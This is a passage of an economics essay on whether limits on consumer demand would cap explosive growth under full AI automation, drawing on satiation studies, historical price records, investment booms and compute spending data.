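Trammell's median estimate for peak GDP growth is about ten times today's rate, or roughly the 30 percent threshold for explosive growth. By "peak" he means a rate that lasts long enough for the economy to grow about tenfold. He gives only a one-in-six chance that the economy is fully automated but GDP growth stays below the threshold, and new goods are just one possible cause of that outcome. So even Trammell thinks his own mechanism is unlikely to keep GDP growth low.

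These numbers are his judgement, not derived from data, and he says he is better at producing ideas than at weighing them. In the earlier interview, he said growth would more likely than not reach ten times today's rate within fifty years, and he put the odds of going much beyond that at about even.

### What to measure instead

Keeping prices fixed at a starting year would remove the changing weights but cause a worse problem. Trammell imagines the oceans turning into orange juice. Measured at today's prices, GDP would rise enormously, though the only benefit would be free juice for people on the beach. He thinks no single number can replace GDP and that the right measure depends on the question. To measure how fast the world feels like it is changing, he tentatively accepts real GDP growth, provided that people's spending roughly follows their attention.

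He suggests energy use as a measure of how quickly civilisation is using up the resources it can reach. This would show an explosion in machine production that GDP missed, at least if the machines needed much more power. But more efficient machines could produce more without using more energy, and energy use could also soar without making anyone better off, for example in an arms race.

Trammell and Jones propose a formula for well-being that needs no GDP figures. It uses the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from what people will accept or pay for small changes in their risk of death. Pethokoukis gives an example in *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that kills one more worker in 10,000, the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

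That value can rise because life gets better or because a dollar matters less to people. Interest rates help to separate the two. Someone with an impatience of 1 percent who is content to lend at 5 percent must expect an extra dollar to be worth about 4 percent less to her each year. So:

growth of lifetime well-being = growth of the value of a statistical life + impatience − interest rate

From 1940 to 2024, the value of a statistical life in the United States rose by 6.0 percent a year, and the interest rate averaged 4.7 percent. If people discount future well-being by 1 percent a year, well-being grew by 2.3 percent a year, or nearly sevenfold in all. The usual method, which calculates well-being from consumption with a fixed formula, gives only about a doubling. Because the value of a statistical life and the interest rate are both in ordinary dollars, the first estimate doesn't require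 a price index or depend on the order in which goods arrived.

The result is fragile, however. Trammell and Jones note in their abstract that if the right interest rate were 4 percentage points above the rate on Treasury bills, well-being would have fallen by more than half since 1940. Even in their baseline, it has fallen by 0.5 percent a year since 1980. That decline may be an artefact of comparing an estimate for 1980 with a government figure for 2024 that rests on a different method. In *Utility Growth and the VSL*, Trammell doubted that we could learn much from such comparisons.

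He also listed other ways the measure could go wrong. People may have become more afraid of death for reasons unrelated to the quality of their lives, such as losing belief in heaven. They may have misjudged risks. Coal miners, for example, may once have accepted too little pay because they thought the work was safer than it was. Or dollars may have lost importance to people faster than lenders expected.

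Full automation would make the measure harder to use. If owners earned 30 percent a year on their machines and discounted their future well-being by 1 percent a year, their well-being would be rising only if the value of a statistical life grew by more than 29 percent a year. If nobody had a job, economists could no longer estimate that value from the pay for dangerous work and would have to rely on what people spend on safer cars and medical care. The measure would also leave out any well-being of AI systems, unless economists could learn what those systems would pay to avoid being shut down.

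## Do households run out of wants?

Most of the examples in which growth fades assume that people tire of each good as they get more of it. Household surveys and long records of prices show fairly clearly that they do. It is much harder to tell whether people also tire of spending in general, as the strongest form of the demand objection requires.

### Food, clothes and telephones

The oldest evidence concerns food. Engel found in the 1850s that the share of a family's budget spent on food falls as its income rises, and economists still regard this as one of their most reliable regularities. *Structural change, Engel's consumption cycles and Kaldor's facts of economic growth* (Foellmi and Zweimüller, 2008) reports that food fell from 28 percent of American household budgets in 1950 to 14 percent in 2000. The share spent on other manufactured goods, such as clothing and appliances, fell from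 about 39 to 28 percent, while the share spent on services doubled from about 22 to 44 percent.

The Italian economist Luigi Pasinetti claimed in 1981 that food is typical, and that a person will buy only so much of any good, however rich she becomes. Chai and Moneta (2014), in *Escaping Satiation Dynamics*, tested this on official surveys of about 7,000 British households a year. They drew Engel curves for 18 overlapping categories of spending in 1974, 1986 and 2001, without assuming the curves' shape, and looked for flat stretches. They called satiation strong where the flat stretch was statistically firm and weak where it wasn't.

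In 1974 all 18 categories showed some satiation, and five showed strong satiation: footwear, furniture, television and audio equipment, domestic services and telephone services. By 2001 only three showed strong satiation and four showed none. Food as a whole was only weakly satiated in both years.

The limits had also moved. In ten of the 18 categories, the level at which households stopped spending more was higher in 2001 than in 1974. For clothing it had nearly quadrupled, while for milk it had fallen to about a fifth of its 1974 level. The limit for television and audio equipment rose even though these goods became relatively cheaper, which on Pasinetti's reasoning should have brought more households up to the limit.

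Chai and Moneta suspect that firms respond to slowing sales by changing the product. In 1974 a household could buy little more than one telephone line and perhaps an extension. By 2001 it could also buy mobile phones and an internet connection. Makers of sweeteners also offered an alternative when health campaigns put people off sugar. But we can't tell from the survey data whether innovation caused the shifts, since British incomes became more unequal and relative prices changed over the same years. The surveys also include few very rich households, so the curves are least reliable at high incomes, which matter most for the demand objection.

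A companion study, *The evolution of Engel curves and its implications for structural change theory* (Moneta and Chai, 2014), found that Engel curves flatten for a wide range of goods but shift over time along with the distribution of income. Moneta and Chai doubt that a flattening curve can predict when demand for a product will slow.

Neither result is much evidence about spending as a whole, because of how economists draw these curves. Chai and Moneta plotted spending on each category against a household's total spending, not its income. An extra pound of total spending has to go on something, so the curves for all goods cannot go flat at once, whatever people want. A household that did not want to spend any more would stop moving to the right on the chart.

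### Cloth, steel and cars

Surveys compare rich and poor households at one time, while the history of single products shows what happened as whole countries got richer and prices fell. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) uses this history to explain why employment in American textiles, steel and car making grew for decades while productivity rose rapidly, and why employment then collapsed.

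In his model, a buyer has many possible uses for cloth, and each is worth a certain amount to her. A first coat is worth a lot and curtains are worth little. She buys cloth for every use that is worth more than its price. With one simple spread of uses, the amount she buys is:

cloth bought = e^(−price)

Here 1 means all the cloth she could ever use. Her spending is the price times the amount.

| Price | Cloth bought | Spending on cloth |
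|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% of the maximum | 0.07 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.27 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 78% | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.09 |

When cloth is expensive, each price cut opens up so many new uses that a household spends more on it. Once the household has most of the cloth it could want, further cuts mostly save it money. Bessen makes this argument about jobs, but it also applies to spending, because he assumes that the price of cloth equals the wage divided by output per worker. Spending on cloth then equals the wages of the people who make it, so if employment in the industry rises and then falls, the industry's share of spending does too.

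Bessen estimated the price elasticity of demand for each industry near the start and end of its data. This elasticity is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent.

| Product | Early estimate | Late estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

At the 1810 figure, halving the price of cotton cloth would have raised purchases more than fourfold and doubled spending. At the 1995 figure, it would raise purchases by about 1 percent and cut spending almost in half. Bessen calls the estimates very rough, and the model ignores substitutes such as synthetic fibres. But it is hard to doubt that demand became less responsive to price. According to VoxEU's *Automation and jobs when technology boosts employment*, the average adult owned one set of clothes early in the nineteenth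 century, and by the middle of the twentieth most people had full closets and were using cloth for curtains and upholstery.

A good can change from a luxury to a necessity over time. Bessen points out that cotton cloth must have been a luxury in the nineteenth century, when Americans' use of it rose a hundredfold, much faster than their incomes. In a survey today, it would count as a necessity, with an income elasticity below one.

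### Light

Light is the product with the longest record. Fouquet and Pearson (2015), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, estimate that its real price in Britain fell 3,000-fold between 1800 and 2000, while total use rose 40,000-fold. Britain's population grew five- or sixfold, so use per person rose roughly 7,000-fold, far more than the hundredfold rise Garicano guessed. Visualizing Energy's *How the price of lighting decreased 12,000-fold in the United Kingdom* gives a 37,000-fold rise per person since 1700. Fuel and electricity became only about ten times cheaper between 1300 and 2000, so most of the fall in the price of light came from lamps that turned the same energy into nearly 1,400 times as much light.

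If the price fell 3,000-fold and use rose 40,000-fold, real spending on light rose about 13-fold. British real GDP probably rose 30- to 50-fold over the same two centuries, which would mean that light's share of spending fell to between a quarter and a half of its old level. The British record therefore supports Garicano's claim that the share fell, but it suggests a much smaller fall than his numbers, which put the share at a four-hundredth of its old level.

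Fouquet and Pearson found that the income elasticity of demand for light rose to 3.5 between the 1840s and the 1890s, and that a 1 percent price cut raised use by 1.7 percent. Light was a luxury, and people spent more on it as it got cheaper. Both figures dropped quickly, but only in the twentieth century. Fouquet (2014), in *Long run demand for energy services*, found that income elasticities for home heating and passenger transport in Britain have also generally risen and then fallen.

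It therefore seems common for demand for a single good to level off, but this usually takes a very long time and a very large fall in price. Growth in demand across the whole economy depends on whether demand for new products starts to rise as demand for old ones levels off.

### A list of wants

Several economists have built models in which people eventually want no more of any given good, yet total spending still grows steadily. These models use hierarchic preferences, meaning that people satisfy their wants in order. In an earlier version by the economist Kiminori Matsuyama, as Bessen describes it, households buy all they want of one product and then move on to the next, and because incomes differ, each product spreads gradually from rich households to poor ones.

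Foellmi and Zweimüller put an endless list of goods in order of urgency and number them i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. With c(i) as the amount a person has of good i, her well-being is:

well-being = sum over all goods of i^(−γ) × ½ × [s² − (s − c(i))²]

The number s is the amount of any one good at which she has had enough. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast goods lose importance further down the list. (The original uses a continuous list, so the sum is an integral.) Because even the first unit of a distant good is worth only a little, she doesn't buy it until she is rich enough. If every good costs a dollar a unit and N is the last good she can afford, she buys:

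c(i) = s × [1 − (i ÷ N)^γ]

total spending = s × N × γ ÷ (1 + γ)

Suppose she wants at most 10 units of any good, γ is 0.5, and she starts with 100 kinds of goods. The table shows what happens as her income doubles repeatedly.

| Kinds of goods she buys | Total spending | Spending on the first 100 kinds | Spending on newer kinds | Share of the first 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $333 | $333 | $0 | 100% |
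| 200 | $667 | $529 | $138 | 79% |
| 400 | $1,333 | $667 | $667 | 50% |
| 800 | $2,667 | $764 | $1,902 | 29% |
| 1,600 | $5,333 | $833 | $4,500 | 16% |

She never spends more than $1,000 on the first 100 kinds, because that would buy 10 units of each. As these goods take a smaller share of her budget, newer goods take a larger one. Each good starts as a luxury and ends as a necessity, but the income elasticity of her total spending stays at one. An economist who surveyed only the first 100 kinds would see strong satiation in all of them and might conclude that she was running out of wants.

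In the model, if nobody invented anything new and the list stopped at 100 kinds, her spending could only triple before she had enough of everything. At 2 percent growth she would reach that point after about 55 years, and at 30 percent after a little over four.

Total spending is proportional to N, the number of kinds of things a person buys. If someone buys 1,000 kinds today, that number has to grow exactly as fast as their spending.

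| Growth of spending | New kinds in the first year | New kinds in the tenth year | New kinds in the 25th year | Kinds she buys after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 24 | 32 | 1,600 |
| 30% | 300 | 3,200 | 163,000 | 706,000 |

In the 25th year of 30 percent growth, she would have to start using about 450 new kinds of goods a day, or one every two waking minutes. Nobody could do that if using the goods took any attention. Linder's point about time applies here too.

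These numbers depend on every good costing the same to make. If the cost of a good instead rose in proportion to its place on the list, so that good 200 cost twice as much as good 100, spending would grow with the square of N. The number of kinds would then need to grow by only 14 percent a year to support 30 percent growth, and our consumer would buy about 27,000 kinds after 25 years. If costs rose more steeply, she would need fewer. Explosive growth in consumption is much easier to imagine with a modest number of elaborate new goods than with hundreds of thousands of ordinary ones.

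Foellmi and Zweimüller say they chose the shape of the list to get steady growth. If the importance of goods fell faster along the list than their formula allows, each new kind of good would add less and growth in spending would slow. The model shows that spending can grow forever even if people reach satiation in every good, but it gives no evidence that the real list of wants has this shape or is endless.

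If utility does have this shape, though, limited wants give people less reason to stop saving than one might expect. In the model, each 1 percent rise in spending lowers the value of an extra dollar by a fixed percentage, however rich the person already is. Nobody offers Trammell's consumer anything new, so for her that percentage grows as she spends more, until she has little reason to invest.

### Who will invent the new goods

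When Foellmi and Zweimüller assume that inventors work for profit, growth can depend on what people expect. An inventor's patent lasts a fixed time, and her profits come from customers who buy goods further down the list as they get richer. The faster the economy grows, the more her market expands before the patent expires. If inventors expect fast growth, they invent more, the new goods absorb the spending, and growth is fast. If they expect slow growth, they invent less, and growth is slow. Both outcomes can be stable if goods lose importance quickly enough down the list. An economy can also get stuck with no growth.

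Even if wants are endless, growth could stall because firms that doubt future demand don't develop the products that would create it. This is a more precise demand objection than the claim that people have enough. One answer is that a government or a few rich firms could pay for the research without waiting for others to become optimistic.

Trammell notes that growth theorists have an explanation for why a large rise in the number of researchers hasn't sped up growth: the range of goods has also grown, which spreads researchers more thinly. If machines did the research after full automation, their number could grow with the economy, so adding 30 percent more kinds of goods each year might not take more research effort per kind than today. Nobody has evidence on whether ideas for goods that people want would keep coming that easily.

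### Higher incomes or lower prices

Economists disagree about whether spending shifts from one kind of good to another mainly because people get richer and want different things or because some goods get cheaper. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri estimate that rising income explains over 75 percent of past shifts, which leaves less than a quarter to prices. Imas says their framework fits the decline of farming, the rise and fall of manufacturing, and the steady growth of services.

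Bessen thinks economists who stress income have neglected prices. Between 1810 and 2011, American real GDP per person rose 30-fold, while the real price of cotton cloth fell about a thousandfold. He notes that the cotton industry began growing rapidly after the power loom arrived in 1814, steel after manufacturers adopted the Bessemer process in 1856, and cars after Henry Ford's assembly line in 1913. If people simply moved on to the next want when they had enough of the last one, each industry would instead have started growing when older markets filled up.

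Both could be right, because Comin and his colleagues studied broad sectors, while Bessen studied single products whose prices fell far more than those of any whole sector. The disagreement affects the demand objection indirectly, because a shift in spending caused by rising income doesn't slow growth by itself. Suppose a household spends half its budget on groceries and half on restaurant meals, and both become easier to produce at the same rate. If its income rises by 10 percent and it buys 5 percent more groceries and 15 percent more restaurant meals, its total spending still grows by 10 percent. The shift slows growth only if the goods that richer people prefer are also hard to produce quickly, which is why Hubmer's finding that richer households favour labour-intensive goods matters.

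If income causes most of the shift in spending, equal progress in producing everything won't stop the shift, but it will stop the shift from slowing growth. If prices cause most of it, the slowdown comes from uneven progress, as in Vollrath's two-good economy, and equal progress would stop the shift too.

### Whether total spending levels off

The broadest evidence against satiation is that total spending has kept rising with income. Americans in 2011 had 30 times the income of Americans in 1810, and their spending went well beyond basic food and clothing. Americans took some of the gain as shorter working hours, but most of it as goods and services.

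Comparing households at a single point in time gives a similar answer over a much smaller range. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, which suggests that wants don't run out at the income of an ordinary well-paid family. But at 30 percent annual growth, spending would rise 4.3-fold in only five and a half years. And most people in the top fifth are comfortable rather than enormously rich.

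The answer is less clear for the richest people, who spend a small part of their income. They may have nearly all they want, or they may want something else more, such as control of a company. Spending records alone can't show which is true.

Asking people how much would be enough has a different problem, because they can only imagine buying things that already exist, or similar things. A British household that said in 1974 that it would never want to spend more on its telephone would have been thinking of the telephone it had, not of a smartphone.

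### What 2 percent growth can say about 30 percent

All this evidence comes from economies that grew slowly by the standards of explosive growth. The next table shows how long some of the changes took and how long they would take if income or productivity rose by 30 percent a year.

| Change | Time it took | Time at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| American real GDP per person up 30-fold | 201 years | 13 years |
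| Output per hour in American steel up 100-fold | 151 years | 18 years |
| Real price of American cotton cloth down 1,000-fold | 201 years | 26 years |
| Real price of British light down 3,000-fold | 200 years | 31 years |

Under explosive growth, a product that took two centuries to go from a luxury to something buyers barely think about could have done so in less than one working life. On this evidence, objectors are at least right that demand for each existing good would level off within the first few decades, and for many goods within the first few years.

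Limits on demand have risen slowly compared with explosive growth. British use of light rose by about 5.4 percent a year for 200 years, and American use of cotton cloth by about 4.7 percent a year during the nineteenth century. The limit on British clothing nearly quadrupled in 27 years, a rise of about 5 percent a year. These are some of the most successful cases, and none comes near 30 percent. Purchases of computing power have grown much faster for decades, but its price fell so quickly that chips remained a modest part of GDP.

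These speeds may reflect supply more than wants. Incomes grew slowly, so households' limits didn't need to rise by 30 percent a year, and nobody could have supplied the goods if they had. If Chai and Moneta are right that firms change their products when sales slow, limits might rise faster when firms run into them sooner. Evidence from slow growth can't test that, because firms had years to notice and respond.

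Fouquet and Pearson (2006), in *Seven Centuries of Energy Services*, warn against relying on past trends for long-run forecasts of energy use, because new technologies, falling prices and saturation can all break those trends. A forecaster in 1890 who applied the income elasticity of 3.5 would have expected the use of light to rise elevenfold with each doubling of income, and would have been wrong about the twentieth century. She would also have had no figures for cars, which had barely begun to sell.

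The evidence that households would keep wanting more is strongest for the first few years, when poorer people would be catching up with today's well-paid families. Beyond that level, growth in consumption would depend more and more on goods that don't yet exist. At 2 percent growth, inventors in Foellmi and Zweimüller's model have to widen the range of goods by a tenth about every five years. At 30 percent, they would have to do it about every four months, and people would have to start wanting the new goods just as quickly.

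## Can investment keep growing without consumers?

Even if households can't take up new goods that quickly, output can grow if somebody pays for things that households don't use. Some of this spending depends on later demand. An apartment block, a steel mill or a data centre pays off when somebody rents it or buys what it makes. But a government that orders a tank, or a billionaire who orders a Moon base, wants the thing itself. If consumption stalled for good, only this second kind of spending could keep growing for long.

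### China

China invested about a third of its GDP in 2000 and about 47 percent in 2011, one of the highest shares any large economy has recorded. Over the same years, household consumption fell from a little under half of GDP to a little over a third. Consumption still grew by roughly 8 or 9 percent a year, but investment grew faster.

Each yuan of investment has added less and less to output since then. Dividing the growth rate by the investment share gives a crude measure of this.

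| Year | Investment as a share of GDP | GDP growth | Extra output per 100 yuan invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 40% | 14% | 35 yuan |
| 2011 | 47% | 10% | 20 yuan |
| 2024 | 41% | 5% | 12 yuan |

To grow by 30 percent a year while investing 47 percent of GDP, the economy would have needed 64 yuan of extra output from every 100 yuan invested.

Part of the decline had nothing to do with consumers. Fewer young people were left in the countryside to move to factory jobs, there was less foreign technology left to copy, and local governments borrowed to build roads and industrial parks that few people used. But housing did run short of buyers, because developers had built more flats than families were likely to need. The government restricted developers' borrowing in 2020, the giant developer Evergrande defaulted in 2021, and in 2024 developers started about two-thirds less floor space than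 in 2019.

Weak consumption was therefore one cause among several. China softened its effect by selling abroad, and its trade surplus passed $1 trillion in 2025, but the world as a whole has nobody to export to.

### The Soviet Union

Soviet planners raised investment from roughly a tenth of output in 1928 to roughly a quarter in 1937, while household consumption fell from about four-fifths of output to a little over half. The state forced peasants into collective farms and took their grain to feed the cities and pay for foreign machinery. Millions died in the famine of 1932–33. Heavy industry grew very fast, and because planners told each enterprise where to deliver its steel or machine tools, managers did not have to worry about whether households would eventually buy anything. This was close to the planned economy in which Tugan-Baranovsky thought production could create its own market.

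The arrangement lasted for decades. By the early 1980s the Soviet Union was investing around 30 percent of output, yet growth had fallen from 5 or 6 percent a year in the 1950s to about 2 percent. A lack of wants can't explain the slowdown, since people queued for meat and waited years for a car. The economists William Easterly and Stanley Fischer argued in the 1990s that it was unusually hard to replace workers with machines in Soviet industry, so once every worker had a machine, another added little.

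That explanation makes the Soviet case weaker evidence against explosive growth, because full automation would remove the shortage of workers. The Soviet record does show that a state can keep investment high for half a century without considering what consumers want, and that it can treat people very badly when it doesn't have to consider their wishes.

### The United States in the Second World War

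American government purchases rose from about 15 percent of GDP in 1940 to nearly half in 1944. Real GDP grew by about 18 percent a year from 1941 to 1943, which made the economy 64 percent larger in three years. Growth of 30 percent a year would have more than doubled it. The country also started with a lot of slack. Unemployment fell from about 15 percent in 1940 to about 1 percent in 1944.

Households contributed little to this demand. The government stopped civilian car production in early 1942 and rationed petrol, meat and sugar, and families ended up saving about a quarter of their after-tax income. The economic historian Robert Higgs argues that even the small recorded rise in consumption is an illusion, because price controls hid inflation and goods got worse.

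The US government also paid for most of the new war factories. Steel and aluminium companies had hesitated to expand because they feared being left with idle plants after the war, as Kalecki's argument would predict. The government was willing to pay because it wanted the aircraft whether or not there would be a market for aluminium in 1946.

The boom ended when peace came in 1945 and the government cancelled its contracts. Government spending fell below a fifth of GDP, and measured real GDP fell by about 12 percent in 1946. But unemployment stayed under 4 percent, because families spent their wartime savings on the houses, cars and refrigerators they had gone without. Consumers who wanted nothing more could not have replaced the government's spending. The government could have kept buying weapons, but only for as long as voters saw a reason to.

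### Who pays for the data centres

The largest current investment boom is in compute. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) put their latest plans for 2026 at $720 to $740 billion. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Most of the increase goes into data centres for AI, although Amazon's total also covers warehouses. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late.

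Epoch AI's *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (2026) adds up above-trend spending on computers, data centre construction and an estimate for networking equipment. The boom is large for one industry but still small for the world economy, since the four companies' increase in 2026, about $320 billion, is roughly 0.3 percent of world output.

If their spending kept growing by 78 percent a year, in a little over six years it would equal all the investment in the world today, which is about a quarter of world output. After that, it could not keep growing much faster than the economy. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that spending on AI capital is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that a faster build-out would require dramatic economic changes.

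The four companies have paid for most of this from their earnings on advertising, shopping and cloud computing, so the money has come from households and from firms that sell to households. But according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the largest cloud companies' capital spending is on course to exceed their cash inflows by the end of 2026. An Italian news report, LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), says that these companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in nine months. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that capital spending could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than the cash available.

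The companies have also committed to spending years ahead. By the end of September, Alphabet, Google's parent, had promised $924 billion of future purchases, plus $152 billion in leases and other obligations, according to Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網, *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出*, 2026). Oracle, by contrast, expects its spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029.

Customers have to pay back the money that lenders and shareholders advance. If the equipment lasts five years and investors want a 10 percent return, the $730 billion planned for 2026 has to bring in about $193 billion a year after paying for electricity and staff. This is about $24 a year for each person on Earth, or a little under 1 percent of what American households spend. If the four companies' spending grew by 78 percent a year until 2031, the equipment then in use would have to bring in about $7.4 trillion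 a year, more than a third of what American households now spend.

Investment in computing has paying customers today. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took in about $110 billion from cloud services in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures in IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026). Google's cloud revenue had doubled in a year. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said customers use new capacity almost as fast as the company installs it. Most of these customers are firms, which buy computing in order to sell something else.

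AI developers are an important exception, because they spend investors' money as well as their own revenue. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* cites an Epoch AI estimate that about a quarter of OpenAI's computing budget in 2024 went to answering customers' requests, and offers a guess that the share is now closer to half. The rest pays for research and training future models. The article repeats a joke that developers want revenue mainly so that investors will fund larger models. The people running these companies may want better AI for its own sake, but their investors mostly want to be repaid, so this spending still depends on finding customers eventually.

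### When cheaper computing means more spending

Compute could take up a much larger share of the world's spending if people bought enough extra compute as its price fell. Spending is price times quantity, so it rises only if the price elasticity is above one, meaning that a 1 percent fall in price raises use by more than 1 percent. The next table applies several elasticities to a halving of the price and to a thousandfold fall.

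| Elasticity | Use when the price halves | Spending when the price halves | Spending when the price falls 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 1.04× | 0.52× | 0.0015× |
| 1 | 2× | 1× | 1× |
| 1.1 | 2.1× | 1.07× | 2× |
| 1.5 | 2.8× | 1.4× | 32× |

A thousandfold fall is realistic. Matching the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4 became about a thousand times cheaper within two years or so.

Two studies have measured elasticities for AI models, which are priced by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Both used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many competing models. The elasticity of 0.06 in the table comes from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah, Clark and colleagues, 2026), which found that a 10 percent lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. But the study compared different models, and better models cost more and attract more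 users. People used Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Gemini 2.0 Flash, even though it cost about $2 per million tokens and Flash cost 15 cents. The comparison therefore can't show how use would change if one model became cheaper and nothing else changed.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, avoided that problem by looking at open models, which several companies host at different prices. Their short-run estimates came out just above one. Part of that response, though, is customers switching from one host to a cheaper one, which adds nothing to total use. The elasticity for AI as a whole is therefore probably lower. Demirer and colleagues saw limited scope for the Jevons paradox, in which a more efficient way of using a resource leads people to use more of it in total. (The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons described it for coal.)

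Neither study settles what happens over ten years. A company that could use AI to check every invoice may need a year to reorganise its accounts department, and a price cut this week doesn't speed that up. Aubakirova and colleagues also found that some very cheap models spread into many more tasks, and they expect buyers to become more sensitive to price as rival models become more alike. Google's own models now process more than four times as many tokens as a year ago, but they have also improved, so we can't attribute the whole rise to price.

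The history of computing gives a longer view. Shulman estimated in his 80,000 Hours interview that each doubling in the amount of computing has brought only about a fifth of a doubling in the computer industry's revenue. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in computing raises revenue about fourfold. If lower prices alone had caused the extra use, the elasticity would have been:

elasticity = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 1.25

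But buyers were also getting richer, which would have raised their use of computers anyway, so the true figure is probably closer to one. Information technology has stayed between about 3 and 4.5 percent of American output since the mid-1980s. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones observes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. People still have to decide which matrices to invert, even though computers can invert them almost instantly.

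Shulman thinks this will change as computers learn to do more of the work. He says extra computing earned little because it sped up a few tasks while everything around them stayed slow. If AI could do whole jobs, he expects each doubling of computing to at least double revenue. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* points out that cheaper AI takes a larger share of spending only if AI and other goods are substitutes.

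For some years this condition might hold easily, because each fall in the price of compute would let AI take over more jobs, and spending on compute would replace the wages for them. But once it had replaced all wages, spending on compute could grow no faster than total spending unless it also replaced spending on land, energy and other equipment. By then the limits on human wants would apply to the products of compute as they do to cotton cloth.

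### The price of an old chip

Trammell offered Patel what he called the pessimistic framing of Moore's law, the tendency of computing's price to halve about every 18 months. In this framing, the value of computation halves every 18 months because "we're running out of uses for computation so fast". He meant that buyers keep buying until the last use is worth only what it costs. When the price halves, they add uses worth half as much to them, such as storing every photograph they take.

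Patel replied that AI may have ended this. He said that an H100, an Nvidia chip that went on general sale in 2023, costs more to rent now than it did three years ago, even though much better chips exist. If the claim is true, people are finding valuable new uses for computing faster than manufacturers can add capacity.

The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). The research firm also reported that some customers were renewing at the rate they had signed two or three years earlier. If prices had halved every 18 months, that rate would have fallen by at least 60 percent.

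The three-year comparison is doubtful, though. IntuitionLabs notes that in mid-2023 Amazon often listed eight H100s at more than $60 an hour, or over $7.50 each. If that price had halved every 18 months, an H100 would have cost about $2.15 an hour by March 2026, close to the actual $2.35. The match is partly luck, because Amazon's price was for renting by the hour, which costs more than a year's contract. Still, the public prices fit Trammell's remark better than Patel's, and the renewals suggest at most that some customers pay the same as before.

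The high cost of running AI models was also encouraging buyers to switch to cheaper models and more efficient workflows, according to Citadel Securities' *Elastic Expectations* (2026), and token prices were beginning to fall by early June. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the prices cloud companies post for renting chips. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median rose from $1.35 to $1.60 an hour for chips released between 2020 and 2023, a group that includes the H100, and fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for older chips. Many uses have evidently moved off the oldest chips, as Moore's law would predict.

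Supply problems also caused some of the rise. SemiAnalysis reports strong demand from AI agents and image and video generation, but it also says that memory prices were four to five times higher than a year before and that server makers were raising their prices. Some operators delayed new data centres as a result. SemiAnalysis arranges chip rentals, so it has an interest in a busy market. A shortage can raise the price of an old chip even if nobody has thought of a new use for it. To replace consumption as the source of growth, compute would have to keep its value while factories made several times more of it every few years, and that hasn't been tested yet.

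### Space

Space is the most obvious place to put an unlimited amount of machinery. A launch on SpaceX's main rocket, the Falcon 9, costs about $70 million and carries around 17 tonnes to low orbit when the booster lands for reuse. That is roughly $4,000 per kilogram. All the world's rockets lift a few thousand tonnes a year.

In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites to serve as data centres. Elon Musk has talked of launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, enough to add 100 gigawatts of AI computing annually. At today's prices, launching them would cost about $4 trillion a year, or 3.6 percent of world output. At $200 per kilogram, it would cost $200 billion. Google, which plans to test two satellites carrying its own AI chips, thinks launch prices might fall that far by the mid-2030s. At that price the computers would be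 the larger expense, since a gigawatt of AI data centre on Earth costs around $40 billion, most of it for chips.

In Shulman's picture of the future, billions of AI researchers run on chips in orbit and send their results, such as drug designs, back to Earth. Moving the chips into orbit gets round the limits on energy and waste heat, but a data centre there still needs customers for its results, just as one in Virginia does.

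A settlement on Mars, a giant telescope or a probe to another star could be built without selling anything to consumers. Besides Musk, those likely to pay for such projects are governments that want prestige or a military advantage, scientists with public money, and people like Trammell's hypothetical man who wants to explore the universe and turn his own head into a "galaxy brain". Governments spent only about $135 billion on space in 2024, a little over 0.1 percent of world output. If that grew by 30 percent a year, it would take about 26 years to match today's world output. Unless a very rich owner or a rivalry between states sped up this spending, it could do little to make up for stalled consumption during the first decade or two of explosive growth.

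Investment could absorb a great deal of output over the following century. Humanity now uses about 10 trillion watts. Shulman estimates that people could capture about a thousand times that on Earth, and about 2 billion times the Earth amount elsewhere in the solar system. If energy use grew by 30 percent a year along with output, it would reach the Earth limit in about 26 years and the solar system limit about 82 years later.

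Then growth would have to slow, however much anybody wanted to build. Suppose settlers spread out from the Sun in all directions at a constant speed. The space they reach grows with the cube of the time since they left, so its growth from one year to the next is:

growth in year t = ((t + 1) ÷ t)³ − 1

| Years since departure | Growth in settled space over the next year |
|---|---|
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 33% |
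| 20 | 16% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

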